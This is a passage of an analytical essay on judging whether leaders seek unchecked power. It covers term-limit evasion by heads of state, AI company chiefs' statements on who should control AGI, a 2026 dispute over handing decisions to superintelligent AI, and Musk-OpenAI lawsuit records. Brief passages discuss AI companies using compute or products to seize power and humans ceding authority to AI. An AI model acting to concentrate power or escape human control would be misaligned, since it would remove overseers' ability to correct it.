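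A leader can also turn an existing party into a personal one. According to *Democracy under Threat* (2023), a report from the American think tank CNAS, Orbán rewrote Fidesz's rules between 2002 and 2010 to give himself control over the choice of local leaders and all parliamentary candidates. These rule changes might have been a better warning of what followed than his speeches. But party leaders in Canada can also block their parties' candidates, so control over candidates is weak evidence by itself.

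### Measuring personal rule

Once a leader is in power, observers can look at who controls the institutions that could remove him. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Frantz developed a measure of personal rule for dictatorships that concentrates on the ruling party and the security forces. As Frantz and colleagues summarize it, the main questions about each are:

- Does the ruler control the important appointments and promotions?
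- Does the ruler command it personally?
- Did the ruler create it?

A dictator who must bargain with generals and party bosses would score low, and one who picks them all and has his own armed force would score high. In the podcast, Frantz treats it as a particularly clear sign when a leader has a personal guard or youth militia that can counterbalance the regular army.

In 2016 Vladimir Putin created a National Guard that answers directly to him and put a former bodyguard in charge. The Kremlin said the Guard's job was to fight terrorism and organized crime. In China, several of the most senior generals have lost their posts under Xi Jinping. Frantz sees this as an attempt to gain full control over the military elite, while the Chinese government describes the investigations as a campaign against corruption. Both could be right, because a ruler can choose which corrupt generals to remove.

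This measure describes how much power a ruler has gathered, which may reflect fear rather than ambition. A dictator who expects a coup has good reason to build a guard even if he wants to retire. The questions also work badly in democracies, where presidents routinely command the armed forces and appoint senior officials. Frantz and her colleagues therefore look only at the party when they study elected leaders.

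### Presidents who try to outstay their terms

A term limit sets a date by which a president must leave office, so it gives observers an unusually clear test of whether the president accepts a check on their power. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) identified 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 when a president's final permitted term was due to expire. It found 60 attempts to get around the limit, six of them for the benefit of a past or future president. By its estimate, about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, rising to about half outside the strongest democracies.

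Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. None of the 60 simply ignored the constitution. They used five legal or nearly legal routes, and some presidents tried more than one:

| Route | Example | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | Paul Kagame, Rwanda | About 60% of attempts |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | Alberto Fujimori, Peru | Every time |
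| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | Evo Morales, Bolivia | All but once |
| Install a successor who will take orders | Vladimir Putin, Russia | About a third of attempts |
| Delay the election | Joseph Kabila, Democratic Republic of Congo | About two-thirds of attempts |

About two-thirds of the attempts to stay in office involved an amendment. Roughly a third of all the presidents who tried to stay failed, mostly because of public resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts, and Versteeg and colleagues found only one court, in Colombia, that had stopped a president. In February 2024, Senegal's Constitutional Council also stopped one when it overturned President Macky Sall's postponement of an election. Sall had cited a dispute over the list of candidates. He left office that April.

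Versteeg and colleagues had to judge what counted as an attempt. They included Zambia's Frederick Chiluba, who dropped an amendment the day before it was due in parliament because he feared losing. They left out Argentina's Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, because supporters had floated a third term but she took no action herself. They also left out Trump's remark in March 2018, days before China abolished its term limit, that America might "give that a shot", because they took it as a joke.

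### China and Russia

China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in March 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. Officials argued that the change brought the presidency into line with Xi's two more powerful posts, as head of the party and of the military. Those posts indeed had no term limits, but Xi could have kept them and handed the presidency to someone else. The amendment was good evidence that he planned to stay, because a leader who expected to retire in 2023 would have had little reason to push through such a conspicuous change. Xi began a third term as president in March 2023.

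Putin's case shows that treating obedience to the letter of the law as a good sign can be misleading. In 2008 he respected Russia's limit of two consecutive terms, became prime minister, and supported Dmitry Medvedev for president. When the two men announced in 2011 that they would swap offices, Putin said they had reached an agreement several years earlier.

In January 2020 Vladimir Putin said it would be worrying to return to the late Soviet practice of leaders staying in power until they died. That March a member of parliament proposed resetting the count of his terms. Putin agreed, provided that the Constitutional Court approved, which it did within days. The constitutional amendments limited future presidents to two terms in total but ignored the terms Putin had already served, so he could stay until 2036. Officials reported that 78% of voters supported them. Putin said that without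 the reset, officials would spend their time looking for his successor instead of working. A ruler who planned to leave might also want to avoid becoming a lame duck, but Putin ran again in 2024.

### A motive, a plan or a risk

An anti-pluralist campaign or a self-made party is mostly a sign of risk. Leaders with either one more often preside over democratic decline, but this pattern doesn't show why. A leader who tries to abolish their own term limit plans to stay in office longer, but may not want to be free of every check.

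A leader's response to being refused more time in office is more informative than the attempt to get it. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe changed the constitution to win a second term and then sought a third. When the Constitutional Court blocked him in 2010, he accepted the ruling and left. In 2009, Niger's Constitutional Court ruled against Mamadou Tandja's plan for a referendum on extending his rule. He dissolved the court and held the referendum anyway. He said the people wanted him to finish his projects.

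Ghana's Jerry Rawlings fits Yarhi-Milo's opportunistic type. He admitted that he had wanted to stay in office beyond his term but said he never tried because he knew it would fail. He handed over power in 2001, so anyone judging him by his conduct alone would have concluded that he was content to leave.

Some of the false alarms in the 771 cases may likewise have been correct about what the leader wanted. Medzihorsky and Lindberg gave Silvio Berlusconi's party an anti-pluralism score of 0.72 in 2001, yet Italy's institutions stayed mostly intact. Nobody can tell from that outcome whether Berlusconi never wanted to weaken them or wanted to but could not. Nor does a decline in democracy prove that the leader planned it, since democracy can also decline for other reasons, for example when a legislature stops doing its job.

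Outside the strongest democracies, the high rate of attempts to stay in office may mean that many presidents want lasting power, or that the prospect of losing office pushes ordinary politicians to cling to it, especially where losing could mean prison. In either case, a clean record before a president is due to leave is weak reassurance, and some rulers gave no warning at all.

### Sitting leaders in 2025 and 2026

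*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), classifies 44 countries as moving towards autocracy, nearly a quarter of the world's total. Ten are new to the list, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy, Slovenia, Slovakia, Croatia, Togo, Madagascar, Kuwait and Cambodia. The label covers a period that can span several governments, so it is not a judgment of the current leader. Madagascar's president, for example, lost power in a military coup in October 2025.

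The most dramatic change was in the United States, whose liberal democracy score fell by 24% in one year and whose rank dropped from 20th to 51st, according to the V-Dem Institute. Nord and colleagues describe Trump's second term as a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. Their measure of how well the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, while their measures of elections stayed stable. Trump said in August 2025 that he was not a dictator. The fall in legislative constraints partly reflects choices by Congress, which his own party controlled, so it doesn't measure his intentions alone.

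In March 2025 Trump said he was "not joking" about a third term. That October he said the Constitution made it pretty clear that he was not allowed to run. By the standard that Versteeg and colleagues used, remarks like these count as an attempt to evade term limits only if he also takes concrete steps.

Leaders elsewhere have taken steps to stay in power beyond term limits. President Nayib Bukele's party, which he founded, controls El Salvador's legislature. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term to six years. Bukele defended the change by saying that most developed countries let a head of government run again indefinitely. This is true of prime ministers, but a parliament can usually remove a prime minister at any time. In 2024 Togo adopted a constitution that moved executive power from the president to a new post without a term limit. Faure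 Gnassingbé, president since 2005, took that post in May 2025. His supporters said the change would make the system more representative.

Several of the same warning signs apply to Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelensky. He had never held office before 2019, his party took its name from his television show, and he stayed on after his five-year term ended in May 2024. But Ukrainian law forbids elections under martial law, and Russia's invasion was a real emergency that he did not create. In September 2025 he said he was ready to leave office once the war was over. There was a stronger reason for concern in July 2025, when he signed a law curbing the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, saying they needed to be cleared of Russian influence. Nine days later, after street protests and pressure from the European Union, he signed a law restoring their independence.

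## Public statements on who should control advanced AI

Heads of AI companies have no elections to cancel or courts to abolish, so people trying to judge their ambitions often start with what they say. They talk a great deal about who should control AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks) and superintelligence, which would far outperform the best human experts. Most of this is cheap talk. Four questions help to pick out the statements that are worth more:

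1. Would a leader who did not hold the professed belief say the same thing?
2. Does the leader say it to different audiences and keep saying it over the years?
3. Does it run against the leader's own interests?
4. Does it commit the leader to something outsiders can check, and did the leader keep the commitment?

The question about disbelievers is the likelihood ratio in plain words, and the other three help to answer it. Someone who is pretending will find it harder than a sincere person to tell everyone the same story for years, give something up for it, or make a promise that others can test. Consistency is the weakest of these checks, because a leader with a good press office can repeat the same message for a decade.

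### Five company leaders

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has opposed concentrated control of AI since at least February 2023, when Bove (2023) reported his view that no single company should own the technology and hoard its benefits. In April 2026, he promised in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". That August, he told a podcaster that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

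He has been less consistent about how governments should exercise control. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By July 2026 he was calling for regulation again, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as trying to take both sides of the debate. Each position suited the mood in Washington at the time, but he may also have sincerely changed his mind as the technology and the politics changed.

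*Our principles* contains little that an outsider could check. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone, but he names no decision that OpenAI would give up. He also says that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some empowerment of people for more resilience. The most testable promise is that the company will be open about when, how and why its principles change.

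In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, named companies like his own as a danger. His essay "The Adolescence of Technology" ranks those who might use AI to seize power: China's Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He called the last item "somewhat awkward" for an AI chief executive to write (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He argued that AI companies have the data centres and expertise, and could use their products to brainwash millions of users. He added that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so many of the other steps towards an AI autocracy would be illegal for them or look very suspicious.

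Amodei doubted that ordinary corporate governance could handle this risk. He suggested that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, spread propaganda through their products, or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The promise about computing power would be especially valuable, because a chief executive planning the kind of coup Forethought describes would need to break it. But in the essay Amodei said only that such promises may be worthwhile, and did not make them on Anthropic's behalf.

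The following month he said on an Indian investor's podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few company leaders had gained "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). He had now given the same message to two quite different audiences. It is harder to say whether the message ran against his interests, because calling your own industry dangerous invites regulation but also makes your company look like the responsible one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, read the essay as both marketing and a call to action.

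In the essay, Amodei had called mass surveillance of a country's own citizens illegitimate, even for democracies. In February 2026 he refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Because the refusal had consequences for his company, it is better evidence than the essay that he meant what he wrote about surveillance, but it is weaker evidence about whether he wants power himself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, while Amodei said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

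Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long proposed international bodies for AI modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the UN's nuclear inspectors. In February 2025 he and a colleague wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". At the same time, Google dropped a checkable pledge it had made in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and the two men pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a call for regulation of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) of 16 July.

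Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that publishing AI models for anyone to download would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone but said Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In July 2026 he again presented widely available superintelligence as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. His stated goal has not changed in two years, but his commitment to publishing models, which outsiders could check, has weakened. Access to Meta's AI also wouldn't give people control of the company, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

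Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, told an interviewer in 2016 that AI power should be spread widely enough that everyone else could overcome one bad actor. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI labs to pause for six months and said decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". He had set up his own AI company, xAI, that month. In July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. Emails from 2017 and his stated reasons for wanting more votes at Tesla show more about how much control he wanted for himself.

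All five men have called for shared or supervised control of AI in some form, so these statements can't be used to tell which of them want unchecked power.

### Three heads of state

Rulers talk more about which country should lead in AI than about which people should control it. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader, a promise he has not had to keep because Russia has not taken the lead.

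Xi Jinping told the G20 summit in November 2024 that AI should not be a game only for rich countries and rich people. At home he has emphasized self-reliance, telling the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in October 2018 that China had to get the core technologies of AI firmly into its own hands. The two aims are compatible, since a country can develop a technology itself and then share it, but a government that is behind also has an obvious interest in asking the leading country to share. In 2025 Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and outsiders can at least watch whether it is set up.

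In January 2025, days into his second term, Trump signed an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". During the dispute with Anthropic, he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. Almost any American president would say that elected leaders, not contractors, command the armed forces, so this statement is weak evidence that Trump wants personal control of military AI. His response if Congress or a court limited what the military may do with AI would be more informative.

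### Altman answers his critics

On 6 April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos that described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Ilya Sutskever and Amodei, who both later founded rival companies, were among the OpenAI staff who wrote the memos. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the magazine's conclusion that most of the people it interviewed thought Altman had an unusually "relentless will to power".

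The reporters also asked Altman whether running an AI company requires more integrity than other jobs. They say he used to answer with a clear yes. This time he said that many businesses can have a huge impact on society. He later sent a written statement saying "Yes, it demands a heightened level of integrity". The difference between the spontaneous and prepared answers is interesting, but one hesitant reply in a long interview is very weak evidence.

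Four days after the New Yorker article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, but nobody was hurt. Altman responded with a blog post, which The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* summarizes. He admitted that he had handled the conflict with OpenAI's former board badly and described himself as "conflict-averse". He said he was proud of having resisted Musk's push for one-sided control of OpenAI. Musk, who sued the company, says it betrayed its founding mission. Altman had called the New Yorker article "incendiary", but later said this was a bad choice of word after a tough day.

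In the post, Altman also compared the fights between AI companies to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that he said the ring was not AGI itself but the idea of "being the one to control AGI". His solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be a voice and a stakeholder but "not to have all the power".

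These replies are more specific than a flat denial, and the admission about the board is somewhat damaging to him. But a chief executive who did want control of advanced AI would have had strong reason to write the same thing that week. The post also gave critics no new way to check or remove him.

Critics would rather judge AI companies by their lobbying than by their public statements. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had quietly opposed bills resembling the rules Altman was publicly calling for. When OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, it said such rules should come from the federal government. The company published a set of policy proposals on the day the investigation appeared. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, called this a cynical communications exercise and asked OpenAI to prove him wrong with actions that required sacrifice. Adrien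 Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who had helped with the proposals, replied that scepticism was reasonable and that "at this stage these are just words".

### The November 2026 dispute

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Its sources, unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions, said some employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it.

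Mills also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In a February interview, he argued that people will want to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources, perhaps following rules derived from human values. But Mills noted that he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

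Amodei replied the same day on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei called letting AI govern a terrible idea, but had mixed views about letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that society might need to limit how freely AI systems build their successors.

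Amodei's distinction answers part of the report. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anyone, so his February remark fits what he wrote in November. An AI that decides how to distribute a country's resources comes much closer to governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks, while Castro reports that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews in favour of democratic oversight. Both accounts can be true if he cited the remarks that supported him and did not address the ones Mills had quoted.

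Other AI leaders had already taken the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a New York Times conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His stated position is therefore very close to Amodei's.

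Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. Everyone involved had a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and they fell below their opening-day price on the day of the dispute. Its competitors stood to gain if the public came to see Anthropic as the company that wanted machines in charge.

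The argument was about whether people or machines should decide, and it left open which people. If AI systems obeyed only a chief executive, a human would still be in control, so someone who wanted power could wholeheartedly support "human control". Handing decisions to AI could also give power to a few people, if they had chosen the AI's values. Neither position is good evidence of what its supporters want for themselves.

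### Four statements put to the test

In June 2023 an interviewer asked Altman whether the world should trust him. Fast Company Middle East printed his answer: "You shouldn't. No one person should be trusted here." He added that he had no super-voting shares, which carry several votes each, and that the board could fire him. The table compares this answer with three of the other statements:

| Statement | Would a disbeliever avoid saying it? | Consistent? | Against the speaker's interest? | Checkable, and kept? |
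|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023: no one person should be trusted, and the board can fire me | No | Mostly | No | Checkable, with a mixed result |
| Amodei, 2026: AI companies are themselves a risk | Perhaps | Yes | Partly | No commitment |
| Xi, 2024: AI should not be only for the rich | No | No, different emphasis at home | No | No commitment |
| Wang, 2026: no handover of society to AI | No | Too little to judge | No | No commitment |

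Altman's statement is the only one of the four that events have tested. The board fired him in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were gone. "The board did that," he said in January 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and added that "this is the structure". His statement was formally true, but it had reassured people because it suggested that the board could remove him and keep him out.

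Even in 2023, Altman wanted only some kinds of checks. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023) reported that June that he would keep OpenAI off the stock market because it might make decisions about superintelligence that investors would find very strange. This remark is consistent with wanting the freedom to put safety before profit, but also with wanting to avoid answering to anyone.

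Amodei's warning is better evidence of his intentions than most public statements, because a chief executive who secretly wanted to seize power would have some reason not to tell the public to watch AI companies. It is not a strong reason, since such a warning can also win trust. His November line that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency is weaker evidence, because he wrote it under pressure, he gave up nothing by writing it, and hardly anyone would publicly disagree.

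The statements by Xi and Wang pass none of the tests but may still be sincere. Chinese companies give away strong AI models, which fits what Xi said, although his speech did not commit him to allowing it. Wang may believe what he wrote, but his post gives an observer no additional reason to think so.

### Mistaking frankness for a confession

People can also read too much into a leader's words. Putin's remark about ruling the world, read as a claim about how powerful AI will be, is close to what Amodei and many critics of AI companies believe, though it sounds like a plan when quoted alone. Musk has said for more than a decade that people will be like pet Labradors next to a superintelligence, and Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI systems running research labs would be "ordering humans" around. Both were describing a future they expected, not saying they wanted to rule it.

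In the same 2023 interview, Altman said he had enough money and wanted "an interesting life, impact", and access to the conversation. Robison (2023) reports him saying that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job. Psychologists define the power motive almost exactly as wanting impact, so his stated wish for it is modest evidence that he has this motive, as most people who run large companies probably do. His remarks are no evidence of power ambition, because he said nothing about wanting to escape other people's checks, and someone hiding such a wish might have talked only about helping humanity.

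If observers treat every frank remark as an admission that the speaker wants power, leaders will learn to stop speaking frankly. The remarks that deserve alarm are those in which leaders say that they personally should hold lasting control, or that nobody should be able to remove them.

A warning about concentrated power can be sincere and also good for business. Zuckerberg's argument for spreading AI widely suits Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and loses little by giving models away. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese companies build powerful models. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, although a large company can afford it more easily than a small one. The chip controls would mainly hold back Anthropic's competitors. Amodei may believe in both equally, but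 his support for testing is better evidence that he would accept limits on his own company.

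## Private messages and diaries disclosed in lawsuits

A lawsuit can force company leaders to hand over emails, texts and diaries that they never meant to publish. The richest such record about AI company leaders comes from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The material includes thousands of texts, email chains and diary entries (The Ringer, 2026). Much of it concerns who would have controlled AGI if OpenAI had built it.

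### How private records become public

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, in a stage called discovery. Most of the documents stay private. Outsiders mainly see what lawyers attach to filings or show the jury, and lawyers pick passages that help their clients.

Even the filings can have large gaps. In the public version of a brief that OpenAI (2025) filed to try to avoid a trial, black bars cover most of the account of the 2017 negotiations. Judges also keep some material from juries. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI's lawyers wanted to introduce a text in which Musk allegedly warned Brockman, days before the trial, that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused because the lawyers should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

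Private messages can be franker than speeches, but they are also written for an audience. Someone negotiating by email wants to win over the other side, and experienced executives know that a court may read what they write. In December 2018 Altman offered to update Musk on fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". OpenAI (2024) published the message in its response to Musk's lawsuit.

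The same collection gives the background to "I agree this feels bad", a line that lawyers kept showing in court. Altman wrote it in October 2022, after Musk complained about OpenAI's valuation. Altman had first sent a draft to Shivon Zilis, a longtime go-between for Musk and OpenAI, and asked her for a "quick read", so the admission was less spontaneous than it sounds.

A diary usually has no audience, but people use diaries to try out ideas they later reject. In Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026), Brockman's journal comes across as a stream of consciousness that moves between different points of view. A line in it may express a lasting belief or one he held only briefly.

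### Musk's terms in 2017

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that this would cost billions of dollars, more than they could expect from donors. They began to negotiate the terms of a for-profit company.

Musk wanted most of the shares. In texts between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September, one of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. He also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September, his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as the proposed new structure.

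Musk's email to Sutskever on 13 September about the board is the most informative document, because it sets out his plan in his own words. He proposed that he and the other early investors, among whom he would hold a large majority, appoint four directors. Ordinary shareholders would elect three more, who would in practice be Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, which would reduce his share of the votes from 57% to 25%. He called 25% his minimum comfort level, and added that if all the other directors opposed the founders, "we should probably lose".

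However, adding or removing a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked every new member. If they were loyal to him, he could have kept his majority for as long as he wanted. Musk wrote in the email that he intended to give up control, but nothing in his outline would have required him to. He may not have noticed this, since he also wrote that he was "super tired" and that the outline was only approximately right.

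On 28 August Zilis told Musk that his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever were open to giving him nearly full control for two or three years. Their one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

### "Honest thoughts"

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown them during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you". As an example, they wrote that he had said he needed the title of chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also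 said he hated being one.

They predicted that Musk would keep control as the company approached AGI, whatever he currently intended. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". This argument does not depend on knowing Musk's intentions, because even a founder who sincerely planned to step back might later change his mind.

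Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in the email that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years. They said they had been ready to ignore the question of control, while Altman had stood his ground. These admissions make the email more credible, because people who are only trying to win an argument seldom criticize themselves.

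They then told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. They did not know why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his "political goals", which they did not describe.

Sutskever and Brockman raised these points as questions, and the published emails contain no direct answer from Altman. He may have answered in person, since the two had asked all four founders to meet that day. Two days later, according to Zilis's notes for Musk, Altman said that he had lost a lot of trust in the pair, found their messages inconsistent and sometimes childish, and needed ten days away to think. The exchange is weak evidence about Altman's motives, but it suggests that they are hard to read, since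 two colleagues who had worked closely with him for almost two years could not work out why he wanted the top job.

Musk answered the email within nine minutes. He told the others to either leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote back the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, but the others did not want that. Musk left the board in February 2018.

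### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal became important evidence because Musk accused him and Altman of promising to keep OpenAI a nonprofit while secretly planning to make money from it. In a 2017 entry, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Questioned by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, Brockman agreed that his stake in OpenAI was now worth close to $30 billion and that he had invested no money to get it. According to Local News Matters, Brockman explained that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked whether Brockman had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

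The date of this entry affects what it suggests about Brockman's honesty, and accounts differ. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote it just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would make the assurance look insincere. Local News Matters dates it to August, before any such assurance, when all the founders were openly discussing how to divide the shares. Gonzalez Rogers dated it to September in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial. She also quoted Brockman's worry that "accepting Elon's terms" would destroy both their ability to choose and the economics. That wording best fits the weeks before 20 September, when Musk's offer was still open.

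The other disputed entries date from November 2017. By then Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on conditions that, by OpenAI's account, included two more board seats for him. Musk's lawyers quoted short passages from that autumn's notes, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer versions. A "b-corp" here is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

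| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer notes add |
|---|---|
| Musk insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | On that call, Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" of this kind that would be a b-corp or an ordinary company |
| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | Sutskever had just said that his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit |
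| They could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Brockman then drafted a more candid statement: they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Brockman had just recorded that Musk supported their attempt to raise money, and called this the best way the meeting could have gone |

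The extra context nearly reverses the meaning of Musk's remark about philanthropy. He was discussing how to leave the nonprofit structure behind, though he also said the nonprofit should continue in some form. The passage about lying sounds like a plan to deceive when quoted alone, but in the longer version its writer may be explaining to himself why he must not make a promise he might break.

OpenAI's longer extracts also contain lines that hurt its case. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also predicted that if they created a for-profit company without Musk, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". In its commentary, OpenAI maintains that nobody lied to Musk and that the preference for a b-corp was not secret. But OpenAI cut part of the November entry from its post and left out two passages that the judge quoted, the question about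 $1 billion and a later line, "it would be nice to be making the billions".

The judge selected her excerpts while deciding whether the case should go to trial. At that stage a court must read the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, which was Musk's. She therefore wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman meant to deceive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, made a stronger claim, saying the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances.

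Brockman also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In court, he denied that this contradicted his commitment to OpenAI's mission. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that he said the move would have served the mission but made it hard to "look at yourself in the mirror". He also testified that he was not ashamed of any of the entries.

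The journal is decent evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich and free of Musk. It contains little about controlling other people or escaping their checks on him. Many employees want to be rich and to have a different boss, so these wishes barely change the probability that he wanted power.

### What the witnesses said about control

Musk testified first. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a champion of AI safety suing a company consumed by profit. He said he had given OpenAI about $38 million and was its biggest backer in 2017, and that his share of the new company should have reflected this. He also said he had begun to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the talks about that company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it. PBS's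 *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that when one of them pressed him about his early emails and donations, Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me".

Altman testified on 12 May that Musk's insistence on complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable". He said Musk had told the others that he needed control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. If this is accurate, the refusal is better evidence of Musk's ambitions than the demand for control. A signed limit would have bound him later, and someone who really planned to step back would have lost little by agreeing to it.

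Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also gives Altman's account of a conversation about succession. Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk answered "something like" he had not thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) summarized the same testimony as saying that Musk wanted control to pass to his children, which leaves out the "maybe" and makes an offhand answer sound like a plan.

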